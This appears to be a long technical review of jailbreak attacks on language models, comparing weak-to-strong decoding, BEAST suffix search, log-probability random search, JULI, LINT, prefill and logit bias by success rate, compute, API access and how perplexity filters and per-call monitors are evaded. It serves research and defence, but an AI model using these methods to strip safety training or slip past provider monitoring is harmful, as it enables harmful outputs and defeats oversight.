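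### A model that resisted most corrections

An attack can have a low success rate even with a large, well-matched pair. Lu and colleagues attacked gpt-oss-120b with a pair built from gpt-oss-20b. They sent 200 requests from each of the HarmBench and StrongREJECT test sets and judged the answers with the HarmBench classifier. The success rates of weak-to-strong and two related rules stayed below 30%. On Llama 3.3 70B, with an 8B pair, the differences between the rules were less decisive.

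Lu and colleagues explain weak-to-strong as a way of combining forecasts. They treat the unsafe small model as a forecast of what the large model would have written before safety training, and the safe small model as a forecast of what the large model writes now. The difference between the two forecasts estimates the effect of safety training, and the attack removes that effect from the large model. Lu and colleagues prove that the best way to do this depends on how one measures forecasting errors. For log loss, which grows as the forecast gives less probability to the token that comes next, the best rule is the weak-to-strong formula with α = 1. For squared error, the best rule adds the difference between the small models' probabilities instead of the difference between their logarithms.

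The proof also guarantees a minimum improvement under log loss, equal to the KL divergence of the unsafe small model from the safe one. In the example with gaps of 3 and −2, this is about 2.33. It is zero where the small models agree, which is consistent with the correction fading there. But the guarantee is about predicting the text from before safety training, and a better prediction is not necessarily a more harmful answer. It also assumes that both small models forecast accurately on average. Lu and colleagues call this assumption idealised, and show that the guaranteed gain shrinks as the forecasts get worse.

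Ratios of very small probabilities can cause problems in practice. Suppose the large model and the unsafe small model each give a nonsense token a probability of one in 100,000, and the safe small model gives it one in a billion. All three probabilities are tiny, but the unsafe small model's is 10,000 times the safe one's. With the R and C values from before, weak-to-strong would raise the token's probability to about 18%. Adding the difference between the small models' probabilities instead would leave it at about two in 100,000.

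Lu and colleagues therefore tested a hybrid that uses ratios to lower the probabilities of some tokens and differences to raise those of others. On gpt-oss-120b, it was the only method with a success rate above 30%, and it matched the rate of the small unsafe model. The attacker already needs that small model to run the attack, so the hybrid's benefit would have to come from better answers rather than from harmful answers to more requests. The mathematics results suggest that this is possible, but they come from a Llama model with artificial refusals.

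The forced openings that Struppek and colleagues tried worked on nearly every request to gpt-oss-120b, given many attempts, and they need no second model or shared vocabulary. The low rates for the other rules therefore don't mean that the model is hard to attack.

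## Using beam search to write an adversarial prompt

An attacker can also use a decoding algorithm to write the prompt. BEAST (Beam Search-based Adversarial Attack) appends a suffix to a harmful request, as GCG does, but builds the suffix one token at a time with a form of beam search. The model then answers the prompt with ordinary decoding, so the attacker doesn't need to control how the software picks the answer's tokens. *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute* (Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues, 2024) introduced BEAST, which was designed to take about a minute per request on a single graphics processor.

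### One round of the search

Ordinary beam search keeps the texts to which the model assigns the highest probability. BEAST uses the model's probabilities first to propose tokens for the suffix and then to measure how each suffix affects the answer.

Each round starts with k₁ unfinished suffixes. For each one, the software runs the model on the request and the suffix so far, as if the user were still typing, and samples k₂ different tokens from the next-token distribution. This produces k₁ × k₂ longer suffixes. The software then closes the user's turn after each suffix and checks how likely the model is to begin its answer with a target sentence that agrees to the request. It keeps the k₁ suffixes that make this opening most likely for the next round. After the last round, it returns the best suffix from any round, which may not be the longest.

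The score is the perplexity of the target sentence:

L(x) = exp( −(1/d) × Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | x, t₁…tᵢ₋₁) )

where x is the prompt with its suffix, t₁ to t_d are the target's tokens, and the sum runs over all d of them. Lower is better, and the minimum is 1. If the target were C alone, the score would be 1 + e^gap, where "gap" is the refusal gap. That is 55.6 with no suffix, and 2 once a suffix has closed the gap.

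With a longer target, the average can be low even when the first token is unlikely. Suppose the target has ten tokens, starting with C, and the model gives each of the other nine a probability of 90%. The score is 1.64 when C has a probability of 1.8%, and 1.18 when C reaches 50%. A suffix can therefore score close to the minimum while the model still refuses 98 times out of 100.

Both steps need a lot of information from the model. Chat APIs that return log probabilities normally return them only for tokens in the answer, but BEAST also needs the probabilities for the next token in the user's message. In its original form, BEAST is therefore an attack on open-weight models.

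### How much work the search takes

Sadasivan and colleagues set k₁ and k₂ to the same number, k, and usually built suffixes of 40 tokens. One run of the model supplies the first token of each suffix. Each of the 39 remaining rounds needs k runs to propose tokens and k² to score the results, so the total is about

39 × (k + k²)

With k = 3, the search evaluates 39 × 12 = 468 sequences, and with k = 15 it evaluates 39 × 240 = 9,360, or 20 times as many. On Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023, the smaller search took 10 seconds and succeeded on 66% of requests. The larger one took 2.65 minutes, about 16 times as long, and succeeded on 98%.

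Other implementations can use even less computation. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) lists 630 forward passes for its version of BEAST and no backward passes, which are the extra step needed to compute gradients.

### Results on models from 2023

The table shows success rates on the first 100 AdvBench requests, with a time limit for each request. All seven models are long outdated.

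| Model | Plain request | BEAST, one minute | BEAST, two minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 7% | 89% | 96% |
| Vicuna-13B | 1% | 82% | 93% |
| Mistral-7B | 43% | 83% | 87% |
| Guanaco-7B | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Falcon-7B | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Pythia-7B | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0% | 9% | 12% |

Guanaco, Falcon and Pythia answered nearly everything without an attack, so their results show little about how well BEAST works. Llama 2 had the most thorough safety training of the group, and BEAST mostly failed on it. The main evidence that the attack works comes from the two Vicuna models, with weaker evidence from Mistral.

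The scoring was also generous, because Sadasivan and colleagues drew five answers to each finished prompt and counted a success if any of them contained no stock refusal phrase. If every answer to every request had the same 36% chance of success, five tries would produce the 89% success rate for Vicuna-7B. A human check gives the scoring some support. Crowd workers judged 50 of the answers from the larger search on Vicuna-7B, with five workers to each answer, and found that 96% answered the request.

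BEAST's lead over other attacks depends on the time limit. Within one minute on Vicuna-7B, the best rival reached 46%. Without a limit, AutoDAN, a genetic search that starts from handwritten jailbreaks, reached 100% in an average of 2.87 minutes, though it relies on GPT-4, which makes it more expensive to run.

BEAST can also look for one suffix that works on many requests, which an attacker can then reuse without repeating the search. It adds up the model's logits over ten requests, samples each new token from the combined distribution, and adds up the ten scores. These suffixes worked on 84% of 80 new requests to Vicuna-7B and on 68% of those to Vicuna-13B.

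### Why the suffixes look more natural

BEAST draws every token from the model's own predictions, so each one plausibly follows the text before it, while GCG can use any token that helps the attack, however odd. But BEAST's scoring step doesn't measure how natural a suffix looks. A larger k gives this step more candidates, including less likely tokens, so the suffixes become less natural as the success rate rises.

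"Natural" is relative here. The survey form that Sadasivan and colleagues gave their crowd workers called the added text "the gibberish suffix".

The difference matters when a service filters prompts by perplexity, which is high for text that a language model finds surprising. Sadasivan and colleagues set a filter to reject any prompt with a higher perplexity than any plain request in AdvBench. The filter lowered BEAST's one-minute success rate on Vicuna-7B from 89% to 70%, and the rate stayed at 70% even without a time limit.

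Other attacks can adapt to such a filter. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, built a filter from counts of how often pairs of tokens occur together in a trillion tokens of text. It stopped almost all ordinary GCG suffixes. But when they restricted GCG to replacements that pass the filter, its average success rate over ten models fell only from 28% to 24%. BEAST stayed at 10% with or without the filter. A plausible suffix is therefore an advantage mainly over attackers who don't know about the filter. The filter can also block ordinary users. It rejected one of 300 test requests in English, but 29% of the same requests in German and 69% in Finnish.

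### Weaker results in later tests

That average of 10% is far below the original results, even though Boreiko and colleagues let BEAST run for longer than a minute. BEAST succeeded on 32% of requests on Vicuna-13B, compared with 82% to 93% in the first tests. Its success rate was 2% on Llama 3 8B and 5% on Llama 3.1 8B. Boreiko and colleagues used different requests (300 from HarmBench), put a safety instruction in the system prompt, and judged success with the HarmBench classifier instead of phrase matching. Each of these changes would tend to lower the rate, but nobody has measured their effects separately.

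*TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) compared 14 ways of searching for a suffix on more recent open models: Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 26B. Every method had the same requests, target sentences and suffix length, and could use about as much computation as one run of the original GCG. BEAST ranked among the weaker methods. It stops by design once the suffix is complete, which took less than a tenth of the permitted computation. But two improved versions of GCG also led the ranking at much smaller budgets, so stopping early doesn't fully explain BEAST's low rank.

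The lack of gradients doesn't explain why BEAST ranked below the leading methods either, since one of the methods replaced GCG's gradient with random numbers and did about as well as GCG. A more likely reason is that BEAST never revises a token once it has moved on to the next, while the leading methods can return to any position in the suffix. Ben-Tov and Sharif ranked the methods by how low a score they reached rather than by how often the model complied, but the two rankings agreed closely (a correlation of 0.90).

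BEAST also struggles when the starting point is poor. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) tried it on a Llama 3 8B model trained to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model is reading for someone else. BEAST failed on all 20 samples when run directly, but a modified version succeeded on 80%. The modified version worked through earlier checkpoints of the model, starting each search from what it had found on the previous checkpoint, and could revise tokens it had already chosen. Only someone with the checkpoints can do this, so the result is more useful to a developer testing a defence than to an outsider.

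### The same search with other goals

The suffix's effect depends on the score used in the search. To provoke factual errors, Sadasivan and colleagues looked for suffixes that made the model's own answer as unlikely as possible. On questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, human raters found that wrong answers rose from 37% to 52% for Vicuna-7B and from 41% to 53% for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

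They also used BEAST for membership inference, which tries to tell whether a text was in a model's training data. The search should find a low-perplexity continuation more easily for a text the model has already seen. Adding BEAST to two existing tests raised their average scores over seven models only slightly, from 58.6 to 59.9 and from 56.4 to 59.1, where 50 is chance.

### Searching with a single log probability

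Random search can work with much less information than BEAST needs. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) read only one number per query, the log probability of a chosen agreeing token at the first position of the answer. Their program randomly changes a few neighbouring tokens of the suffix, queries the model again, and keeps the change if that probability rises.

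In the R and C example, the program would start with C's log probability at −4.018. It would keep a change that raised this to −3.9 and discard one that lowered it to −4.1. At −0.69, C is as likely as R. The search can take thousands of queries, but it needs no gradients or probabilities for the user's own text, so it can run through an API that returns log probabilities for the answer.

Some APIs return only the 20 most likely tokens, so the search can't measure its progress when the agreeing token ranks lower. Andriushchenko and colleagues solved this with a long handwritten prompt that pushed the agreeing token into the top 20. Because that prompt was itself a jailbreak, the table separates its effect from the effect of the search on 50 AdvBench requests, with GPT-4 judging the responses. In the last column, the search began from a suffix that had already worked on an easier request.

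| Model | Handwritten prompt only | With random search | With random search from an earlier success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-7B | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | not reported | 96% |
| GPT-4o, with a prompt written for it | 72% | not reported | 100% |

On the two Llama models, the prompt alone never succeeded, so every success required the search. The prompt mattered more on GPT-4o, where the general version succeeded on none of the requests and adding the search barely helped. The attack needed no search on GPT-3.5 Turbo. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and OpenAI, Meta and Google have since replaced them.

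Later comparisons also suggest that the prompt matters. In Boreiko and colleagues' tests, random search with the handwritten prompt averaged an 89% success rate over the ten models, while GCG without one averaged 28%. Ben-Tov and Sharif tried the same prompt on Gemma 3 12B and found that it helped more than any other improvement they tested, but the gain came mainly from the prompt itself, not the suffix inside it. A high success rate for this attack is therefore weak evidence of how much log probabilities alone help an attacker.

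Noise in the API made the search less efficient, though it still largely succeeded. Andriushchenko and colleagues sent one query to GPT-4 Turbo 1,000 times, at temperature zero and with a fixed random seed, and got varying log probabilities. If C's value varies by 0.2 between identical queries, a change that seems to add 0.1 may have had no effect.

Two earlier attacks used logit bias to obtain log probabilities that the API did not list. OpenAI then deliberately stopped the bias from affecting the reported log probabilities, which broke both attacks. Binary search with logit bias is slower, but it doesn't need the bias to change the reported values.

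Anthropic's API returned no log probabilities, so Andriushchenko and colleagues could not run random search directly on Claude. Instead, they sent Claude models the handwritten prompt with suffixes they had found on GPT-4. This succeeded on 100% of requests to Claude 3 Sonnet and 96% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but on none to Claude 2.1 or Claude 3 Opus. Withholding log probabilities therefore protected some models more than others.

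### Searching for a smaller refusal gap

The log probability of one agreeing token does not reflect which refusals compete with it. Li and Liu instead use the refusal gap to guide a search. Like BEAST, their method considers only tokens that are already likely under the model. It estimates how much each token would reduce the gap, then adds those with the largest reductions until their total exceeds the starting gap. With a gap of 4, tokens with estimated reductions of 2.5, 1.0 and 0.7 would bring it to −0.2 and give C a probability of 55%.

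The estimates are rough because each added token changes the effect of the next, so the method tries all 120 orders of five promising pieces and measures the results. The estimates still help. The highest-ranked single token closed the gap by 2.1 to 4.8 logits, depending on the model, while a random choice from the same plausible tokens closed it by 1.0 on Llama and widened it on Gemma and Qwen.

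The search takes the equivalent of about 26,000 forward passes, or two minutes on one data-centre processor, to produce eight suffixes for a family of models. That is nearly three times as much computation as BEAST's larger search, but BEAST's figure is for one request and these suffixes are meant for any request. Li and Liu add a short agreeing phrase to each suffix, so the table includes the success rate of such a phrase alone. The figures are for AdvBench, and an answer counted as a success only if a model judge rated it as complying and staying on topic.

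| Model | Agreeing phrase alone | Best single suffix | Any of eight suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.5% | 57.7% | 83.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.0% | 55.6% | 83.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16.5% | 14.0% | 37.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 5.2% | 15.4% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.7% | 67.5% | 91.5% |

On Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B, a single suffix did no better than the phrase. Much of the rise in the last column comes from having eight tries. Random suffixes with an agreeing phrase had an average success rate of 61.3% on HarmBench across 13 models, compared with 75.8% for the eight suffixes from the search. The search made the most difference on Qwen2.5-72B, where its suffixes succeeded at least eight times as often as random or GCG suffixes with the same number of tries.

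A perplexity filter hardly affected the attack because its tokens are plausible. The attack's average success rate on AdvBench fell from 76.9% to 76.0%, while GCG's fell from 64.7% to 1.0%.

Li and Liu ran every search on a small model, with 0.5 to 2 billion parameters, and then used the suffixes unchanged on larger models in the same family. The attacker therefore needs scores only from the small model and can attack the larger one by sending it text alone.

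## How much faster these attacks are than prompt search

An attack on decoding usually takes little longer than generating an ordinary answer, because it doesn't have to search for a prompt that works. In the most direct comparison, on one machine, JULI took 0.71 seconds and GCG took 937, about 1,320 times as long. The gap is much smaller with newer prompt attacks, and it can disappear when the attacker has to go through an API.

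### Where GCG's time goes

GCG's standard run checks 512 candidate suffixes in each of 500 steps, which makes 256,000 evaluations, plus 500 gradient computations. Zou and colleagues call the evaluations "by far the dominant computation". Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, put attacks on a common scale by counting arithmetic operations. They estimate the cost of a forward pass as

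operations ≈ 2 × N × L

where N is the number of parameters and L the number of tokens. Their lighter version of GCG checks 128 candidates per step, and they count the gradient as three more passes. The gradient therefore makes up only about 2% of the search, and dropping it saves little unless the search also tries fewer candidates.

If the request and suffix together have 100 tokens, the standard run takes about 51 million operations per model parameter, while writing a 500-token answer takes about 1,000. The difference in time is smaller, because a graphics processor can check many suffixes at once but must write an answer one token at a time.

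A caller who controls decoding skips this search. In the R and C example, adding 4 to C's logit closes the gap.

### What "one forward pass" means

Zhao and colleagues compared the minimum number of model runs that each kind of attack needs to succeed.

| Strategy | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Another model writes the prompt | about 10 | 0 |
| Prompt optimisation, such as GCG | about 1,000 | about 100 |
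| Retraining the target model | 1 | about 100 |
| Trying different sampling settings | about 10 | 0 |
| Weak-to-strong | 1 | 0 |

The "1" in the last row means one generated answer, not one model run. A model runs once for every token it writes, and weak-to-strong runs three models, so a 500-token answer takes 1,500 runs.

The figures for prompt optimisation aren't in the same unit either. In GCG, 100 backward passes correspond to 100 steps, which would check 51,200 candidates in the standard setup. That matches the figure of "about 1,000" forward passes only if a batch of some 50 candidates counts as one pass.

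Zhao and colleagues estimate that using two 7B models to steer a 70B model adds 20% to the computation, since the pair has a fifth as many parameters as the target. A pair of 1.3B models adds only 3.7%. But the 7B pair more than doubles the computation for a 13B target, and three of the five models the researchers attacked were that size.

### Timings on one machine

Wang and colleagues timed the attacks on Llama 3 8B with two A5000 graphics processors. The last column of the table applies a formula from *TRACE* (2026) to their results, dividing the average time per attempt by the success rate to get the expected time for one success. Only answers to AdvBench requests that got the top Info Score of 5 count as successes.

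| Attack | Seconds per attempt | Relative to JULI | Top-rated answers, out of 520 | Seconds per top-rated answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 937 | 1,320 times | 15 | about 32,500 (9 hours) |
| LINT | 99.7 | 140 times | 118 | 439 |
| Emulated disalignment | 2.32 | 3.3 times | 178 | 6.8 |
| Weak-to-strong | 1.39 | 2.0 times | 32 | 23 |
| JULI | 0.71 | 1 | 167 | 2.2 |

When success is taken into account, JULI's speed advantage over GCG grows to almost 15,000 times, mainly because GCG did so badly in these tests. LINT is the slowest of the decoding attacks because it searches, comparing many candidate sentences each time it intervenes.

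However, time per success can be misleading. Plain requests got 3 top-rated answers out of 520. At about 0.7 seconds each, that is one success every two minutes, which makes plain requests look faster than GCG or LINT. This measure counts all successes equally, but an attacker usually wants an answer to one particular request, which a plain request may never get.

Running several models also takes longer than their parameter counts would suggest. A retrained copy of the target, which uses ordinary decoding, took 0.70 seconds, and JULI's small network added only about 1% to that time. Weak-to-strong took twice as long as the retrained copy, although its two 1B models add only about 25% more parameters. Running three models for each token probably adds delays that don't depend on their size.

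### What the timings leave out

Wang and colleagues assumed that the attacker already had the unsafe models that weak-to-strong and emulated disalignment need. This is reasonable for emulated disalignment if the developer has released a base model, but weak-to-strong requires someone to retrain the small model first. Zhao and colleagues retrained theirs on 100 harmful examples, going through them 15 times.

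This preparation takes much less compute than GCG. If each example has 200 tokens and a backward pass takes twice as much compute as a forward pass, the retraining needs about 1.8 million operations per parameter. That is roughly 3.5% of one standard GCG run on a model of the same size, and the attacker only has to do it once. JULI's network also needs training, on 100 question-answer pairs, but it has only about 10 million trainable parameters. The harmful examples may be harder to obtain than the compute, and none of the timings include collecting them.

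Some attacks take longer to prepare. *Silencing the Guardrails* (2026) reports that retraining the target to stop refusing takes 432 minutes. That is about as long as 28 GCG runs at 937 seconds each, so it would save time only for someone with at least that many requests.

GCG's running time varies widely between papers. It took about 10 minutes per prompt in *One Leak Away* (2025) and 123 minutes on four processors in *Cascade* (2026), which allowed up to 1,000 steps. *Silencing the Guardrails* cites 1.5 hours from earlier work. The figure of 1,320 therefore describes one setup, and the evidence doesn't support a more precise estimate than "hundreds to thousands of times" faster.

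Success rates for GCG vary too. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis list published figures from 23.7% to 88% for Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model. Part of this range comes from differences between the experiments. Zou and colleagues got the 88% from a single suffix, tested on the same 25 requests they had used to build it. When they built a separate suffix for each request, 56% of the suffixes worked.

Counting the time spent judging answers can shrink the gap further. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis used about 64 processor-hours to run GCG on 100 requests and about 7 for their whole prefill experiment, only a ninefold difference. Writing the prefills took almost none of those 7 hours, which went on generating answers from three models and judging them with a 27B model. An attacker who reads the answers can skip the judging.

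### Prompts that an attacker can reuse

The timings include a new GCG search for every request, but an attacker can often reuse a suffix. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis needed about 16 processor-hours to build universal suffixes for three models, or a little over 5 hours per model. Spread over 1,000 requests, that is about 19 seconds each, and someone who copies a published suffix needs no search time. However, on two of their three models, the universal GCG suffixes did hardly better than plain requests.

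Suffixes made for one request can also work on others. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) tested 1,200 such suffixes on Gemma 2 2B with 741 harmful instructions, and most worked on at least 2% of the instructions.

An attacker can also run the search on a smaller model. Ehghaghi and colleagues built GCG suffixes on a 0.5B Qwen model and sent them to Qwen3-8B. Each pass took about a sixteenth of the compute it would take on the larger model, but the suffixes succeeded on only 15% of requests, and searching beyond the first few steps didn't help.

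### Newer and simpler prompt attacks

GCG has become faster since 2023. *SlotGCG* (2026) places the adversarial tokens at vulnerable positions within the prompt instead of always at the end, which cut the average number of steps to success from 138 to 41 on Llama-2-7B and from 79 to 19 on Llama 3.1 8B. *Accelerating Suffix Jailbreak attacks with Prefix-Shared KV-cache* (2026) stores the model's computation on the request and reuses it for every candidate suffix, which saved an average of 40% of the time across six attacks. If both savings applied in full to Wang and colleagues' test, GCG would take about 138 seconds, still 194 times as long as JULI.

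BEAST, at about a minute per request, is faster than that, and some newer prompt attacks are even faster. *Advancing Jailbreak Strategies* (2025) combined a prompt written by another model with a single optimised token, which took 18 to 20 seconds on Llama 3 8B and Vicuna-7B. In *Efficient and Stealthy Jailbreak Attacks via Adversarial Prompt Distillation* (2025), a small model trained in advance wrote each attack prompt in 0.23 seconds. Against most targets, 80% of requests succeeded within 20 attempts. Writing a prompt this way takes less time than the target model takes to answer it, so the total time depends on the number of attempts.

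Older, simpler attacks also need much less computation than GCG. Ehghaghi and colleagues measured the computation each attack needed to succeed on half of the HarmBench requests to Qwen2.5-7B. Even a light version of GCG, limited to ten steps, needed about 400 trillion operations. PAIR, in which another model rewrites the prompt after each failure, needed 39 trillion, and a set of fixed templates from 2023 needed 23 trillion. A template that works on the first try takes about as much computation as a prefill that works on the first try. Attacks on decoding are therefore much faster than searching for a prompt, but not necessarily faster than using one that already exists.

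### One API call for every token

On a hosted model, JULI needs a separate call for every token, so a 500-token answer takes 500 calls. The calls must run one after another, because each depends on the token chosen before it. If each call takes half a second, the answer takes over four minutes, about 350 times as long as the 0.71 seconds Wang and colleagues measured on their own machine.

Each call also resends the request and the answer so far. For a request of q tokens and an answer of n tokens, the total input is

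n × q + n × (n − 1) / 2

With a 50-token prompt (q = 50) and a 500-token answer (n = 500), generating the answer token by token takes 149,750 input tokens, compared with 50 for an ordinary call. *Reasoning-targeted Jailbreak Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists Qwen2.5-Max at $1.60 per million input tokens and $6.40 per million output tokens. At those prices, an ordinary answer would cost about 0.3 cents and the token-by-token version about 24 cents, a 74-fold increase that is still too small to deter anyone.

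Most other attacks need far fewer calls to a hosted model.

| Attack | Calls for one 500-token answer |
|---|---|
| Prefill or a required format | 1 |
| Suffix found earlier on an open model | 1 |
| The prompt attack in *Reasoning-targeted Jailbreak Attacks* | 3, including one to judge the answer |
| PAIR with a typical limit | up to 20 |
| Repeated sampling | 1 per try |
| JULI | 500 |
| Random search using log probabilities | up to thousands |

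The prompt attack with three calls took 3 minutes and 10 seconds, most of it spent running a 14B model on the attacker's own machine to prepare the prompt. JULI took longer, at four minutes in the example. Repeated sampling can use many calls, but an attacker can send them all at once. In *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), Best-of-N's random changes to the prompt succeeded on 11.3% of requests to a Llama model with one draw and 89.0% with 100.

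### What speed changes for a defender

For an open-weight model, speed mainly affects how many requests an attacker has time to make. Someone who wants one answer can wait 16 minutes for a GCG run. For 10,000 requests, the same setup would take 108 days with GCG and two hours with JULI.

Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that defenders should aim to make attacks require too much computation to be worthwhile, since perfect robustness is unrealistic. Their own results show how hard this is when several attacks are available. Between the 0.5B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5, the computation needed for 50% success rose 20-fold for GCG but only 2.8-fold for templates. An attacker will choose whichever working method needs the least computation, so defenders have to judge a model's robustness by that method.

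For a hosted model, the provider can also watch for attacks and stop them. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates the cost of finding a reusable jailbreak as the price per attempt, times the number of candidates tried, times the attempts needed to test each one. A faster attack lowers the price per attempt, but the other two factors determine how much suspicious traffic the attacker sends.

Suppose a monitor has a 1% chance of catching an attack on each call. If calls are independent, an attack that needs one call escapes 99% of the time, one that needs 20 escapes 82% of the time, and one that needs 500 escapes less than 1% of the time. Real calls aren't independent, because a monitor that misses one call may miss similar ones. Even so, an attack that finishes in one call leaves the provider no time to react, so only a check on that request or its answer can stop it.

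Menon and Cheng (2026), in another paper called *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, tried to build this into the success rate. They give each successful attack a score of

1 − 0.2 × (K / N)²

where K is the number of extra calls and N is the maximum allowed. A single-call attack scores 1, and one that uses the whole allowance scores 0.8. On three older open models, the discount lowered GCG's success rate by 7.0 to 8.7 points and PAIR's by 3.4 to 12.

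The size of the discount is a poor guide to the risk of detection. N was 250 for GCG and 20 for PAIR, so 20 calls by PAIR get the same discount as 250 by GCG. The measure also counts GCG's search steps as chances to catch the attacker, even though a provider would see only the finished prompt. GCG needs gradients, so the search runs on a copy of a model that the attacker controls.

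## What each attack needs from the model's outputs

Most attacks on decoding need less access than GCG, which relies on gradients. For each attack, the table lists what the attacker must read besides the finished answer, what they must change besides the prompt, and what else they must have.

| Attack | Must read | Must change | Also needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Nothing more | Nothing more | A scorer to pick out the harmful answers |
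| Changed sampling settings | Nothing more | Temperature, top-k or top-p | A scorer, as above |
| Logit bias | Nothing more | The logits of chosen tokens | The model's vocabulary |
| Prefill | Nothing more | The first words of the answer | An API that continues a partial answer |
| Required format | Nothing more | Which tokens can appear | Constrained decoding |
| LINT | The top 1,000 tokens by default, at a few positions | One token at each of those positions | A scorer for candidate sentences |
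| JULI | The top 5 log probabilities at every position | The choice of every token | A small trained network and the model's vocabulary |
| Weak-to-strong | The full distribution at every position | The choice of every token | A safe and an unsafe small model with the same vocabulary |
| Emulated disalignment | The full distributions of the chat and base models | The choice of every token | A base model with the same vocabulary |
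| GCG | Gradients and the probability of a target sentence | Nothing more | A target sentence |
| BEAST | Next-token probabilities inside the user's message, and the probability of a target sentence | Nothing more | A target sentence |
| Random search | The log probability of one agreeing token | Nothing more | Usually a handwritten jailbreak prompt |

Wang and colleagues published a similar comparison of six attacks, but it lists only two kinds of access, weights and log probabilities. Its entry for JULI therefore leaves out prefill, which JULI also needs on a hosted model.

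### Attacks that read no probabilities

A caller can use prefill or a required format to override the model's first choice without measuring it. A caller who writes C into the answer gets C whether its log probability was −4 or −14. Hiding log probabilities therefore does nothing against these attacks. It also does little against logit bias, because a caller can choose a bias larger than any likely refusal gap.

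The usual labels don't show this difference. In *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) class all attacks that use output probabilities as white-box and warn that they may work less well through a restricted API. The warning fits weak-to-strong, which needs the full distribution. But the same class includes LINT, which its inventors also ran on three OpenAI models through an API. The survey lists only Vicuna and Llama models as LINT's targets.

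### How many tokens LINT and JULI need to see

Wang and colleagues say LINT needs the top 500 tokens, and they know of no current API that returns that many. Zhang, Shen and colleagues used the top 1,000 by default in the original experiments, where the best candidate usually ranked within the top 500. Neither number is a minimum, and the table shows first-attempt success rates for shorter lists on 50 harmful requests, with and without a short agreeing phrase at the start of the answer.

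| Model | Tokens visible | LINT alone | With an agreeing opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 1,000 | 94% | 96% |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 50 | not reported | 94% |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 5 | 8% | 66% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 5 | 76% | 76% |
| text-davinci-003 | 5 | 46% | 92% |

All three models are long outdated. On the Llama model, cutting the list to five tokens nearly stopped LINT, but starting the response with agreement restored most of its success. A caller who can prefill the response can therefore make up for much of the information missing from a short list.

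The OpenAI models continued whatever text the caller sent, so LINT could force a token by adding it to the text. LINT needed an average of 36 queries per answer for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct and 104 for text-davinci-003. Zhang, Shen and colleagues suspect that text-davinci-003 did worse because it knew less. The 92% in the last column makes that unlikely, since a compliant opening adds no knowledge. It is more probable that the compliant openings often ranked below fifth.

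LINT's success also depends heavily on its scorer. On Llama-2-70B-Chat with 1,000 tokens visible, its success rate was 94% with the original scorer, 68% with a classifier for harmful text, and 28% with a filter for negative words.

JULI was designed to work with only the top five log probabilities, but it works better with more access. On Llama 3 8B, its average Info Score on AdvBench was 3.44 out of 5 with the model's weights, 3.05 with the full distribution but no weights, and 2.21 with only the top five log probabilities. Plain requests scored 0.39. Going from the full distribution to five tokens lowered the score by more than a quarter, though Wang and colleagues call the decrease "not significant". On the version defended with Circuit Breakers, the score fell from 2.35 with the weights to 0.75 through a simulated API, not far above the 0.41 for plain requests.

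### Why BEAST doesn't fit a chat API

BEAST needs probabilities for tokens in the user's message and for a target sentence that the model usually hasn't written. A chat API normally returns neither.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI once let callers get log probabilities for the tokens of the prompt as well as the answer. A caller could have scored the target sentence in one call by putting it in the prompt and reading the probability of each token. OpenAI removed that option in 2023.

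Software for running open models still offers something similar. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (2026) describes inference engines that score an entire given text in one call. According to the paper, these scores do not exactly match the probabilities the engine uses to generate text, because scoring and generation run through different code. The mismatch matters for precise measurement but probably not for BEAST, which only has to rank suffixes.

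On a chat API with prefill and log probabilities, a caller could still score a target one token at a time, as long as the API returned a log probability for every token in the target. With a ten-token target, BEAST's smaller search would need 3,510 calls to score its 351 candidate suffixes. The caller would also need another model to propose the suffix tokens. Random search avoids both problems by reading a single token at the start of the answer and changing the suffix at random.

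### What a short list leaves out

When an API returns only the top k log probabilities, a token outside the list could have any probability up to that of the last token on it. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026) states this formally and adds that ordinary log probabilities also reveal the total probability of everything hidden. Together these facts give

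p(hidden token) ≤ min( pₖ, 1 − Σ p(listed tokens) )

where pₖ is the probability of the last listed token. Neither fact gives a lower limit above zero.

In the R and C example, suppose R still has a logit of 4 and C a logit of 0, but four more tokens that begin refusals have logits of 3, 2.5, 2 and 1. An API that returns only the five most likely tokens gives log probabilities of −0.585 for R and −1.585, −2.085, −2.585 and −3.585 for the others. It omits C, which ranks sixth with a log probability of −4.585, or a probability of about 1.02%.

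The last listed token has a probability of 2.8%, so C can't exceed that. The five listed probabilities add up to 98.98%, which lowers the limit to 1.02%. If C were the only hidden token, its probability would be exactly 1.02%. In a real vocabulary, tens of thousands of tokens share the remainder, so C could have almost none of it. The caller knows that the refusal gap is at least 4, but not how much larger.

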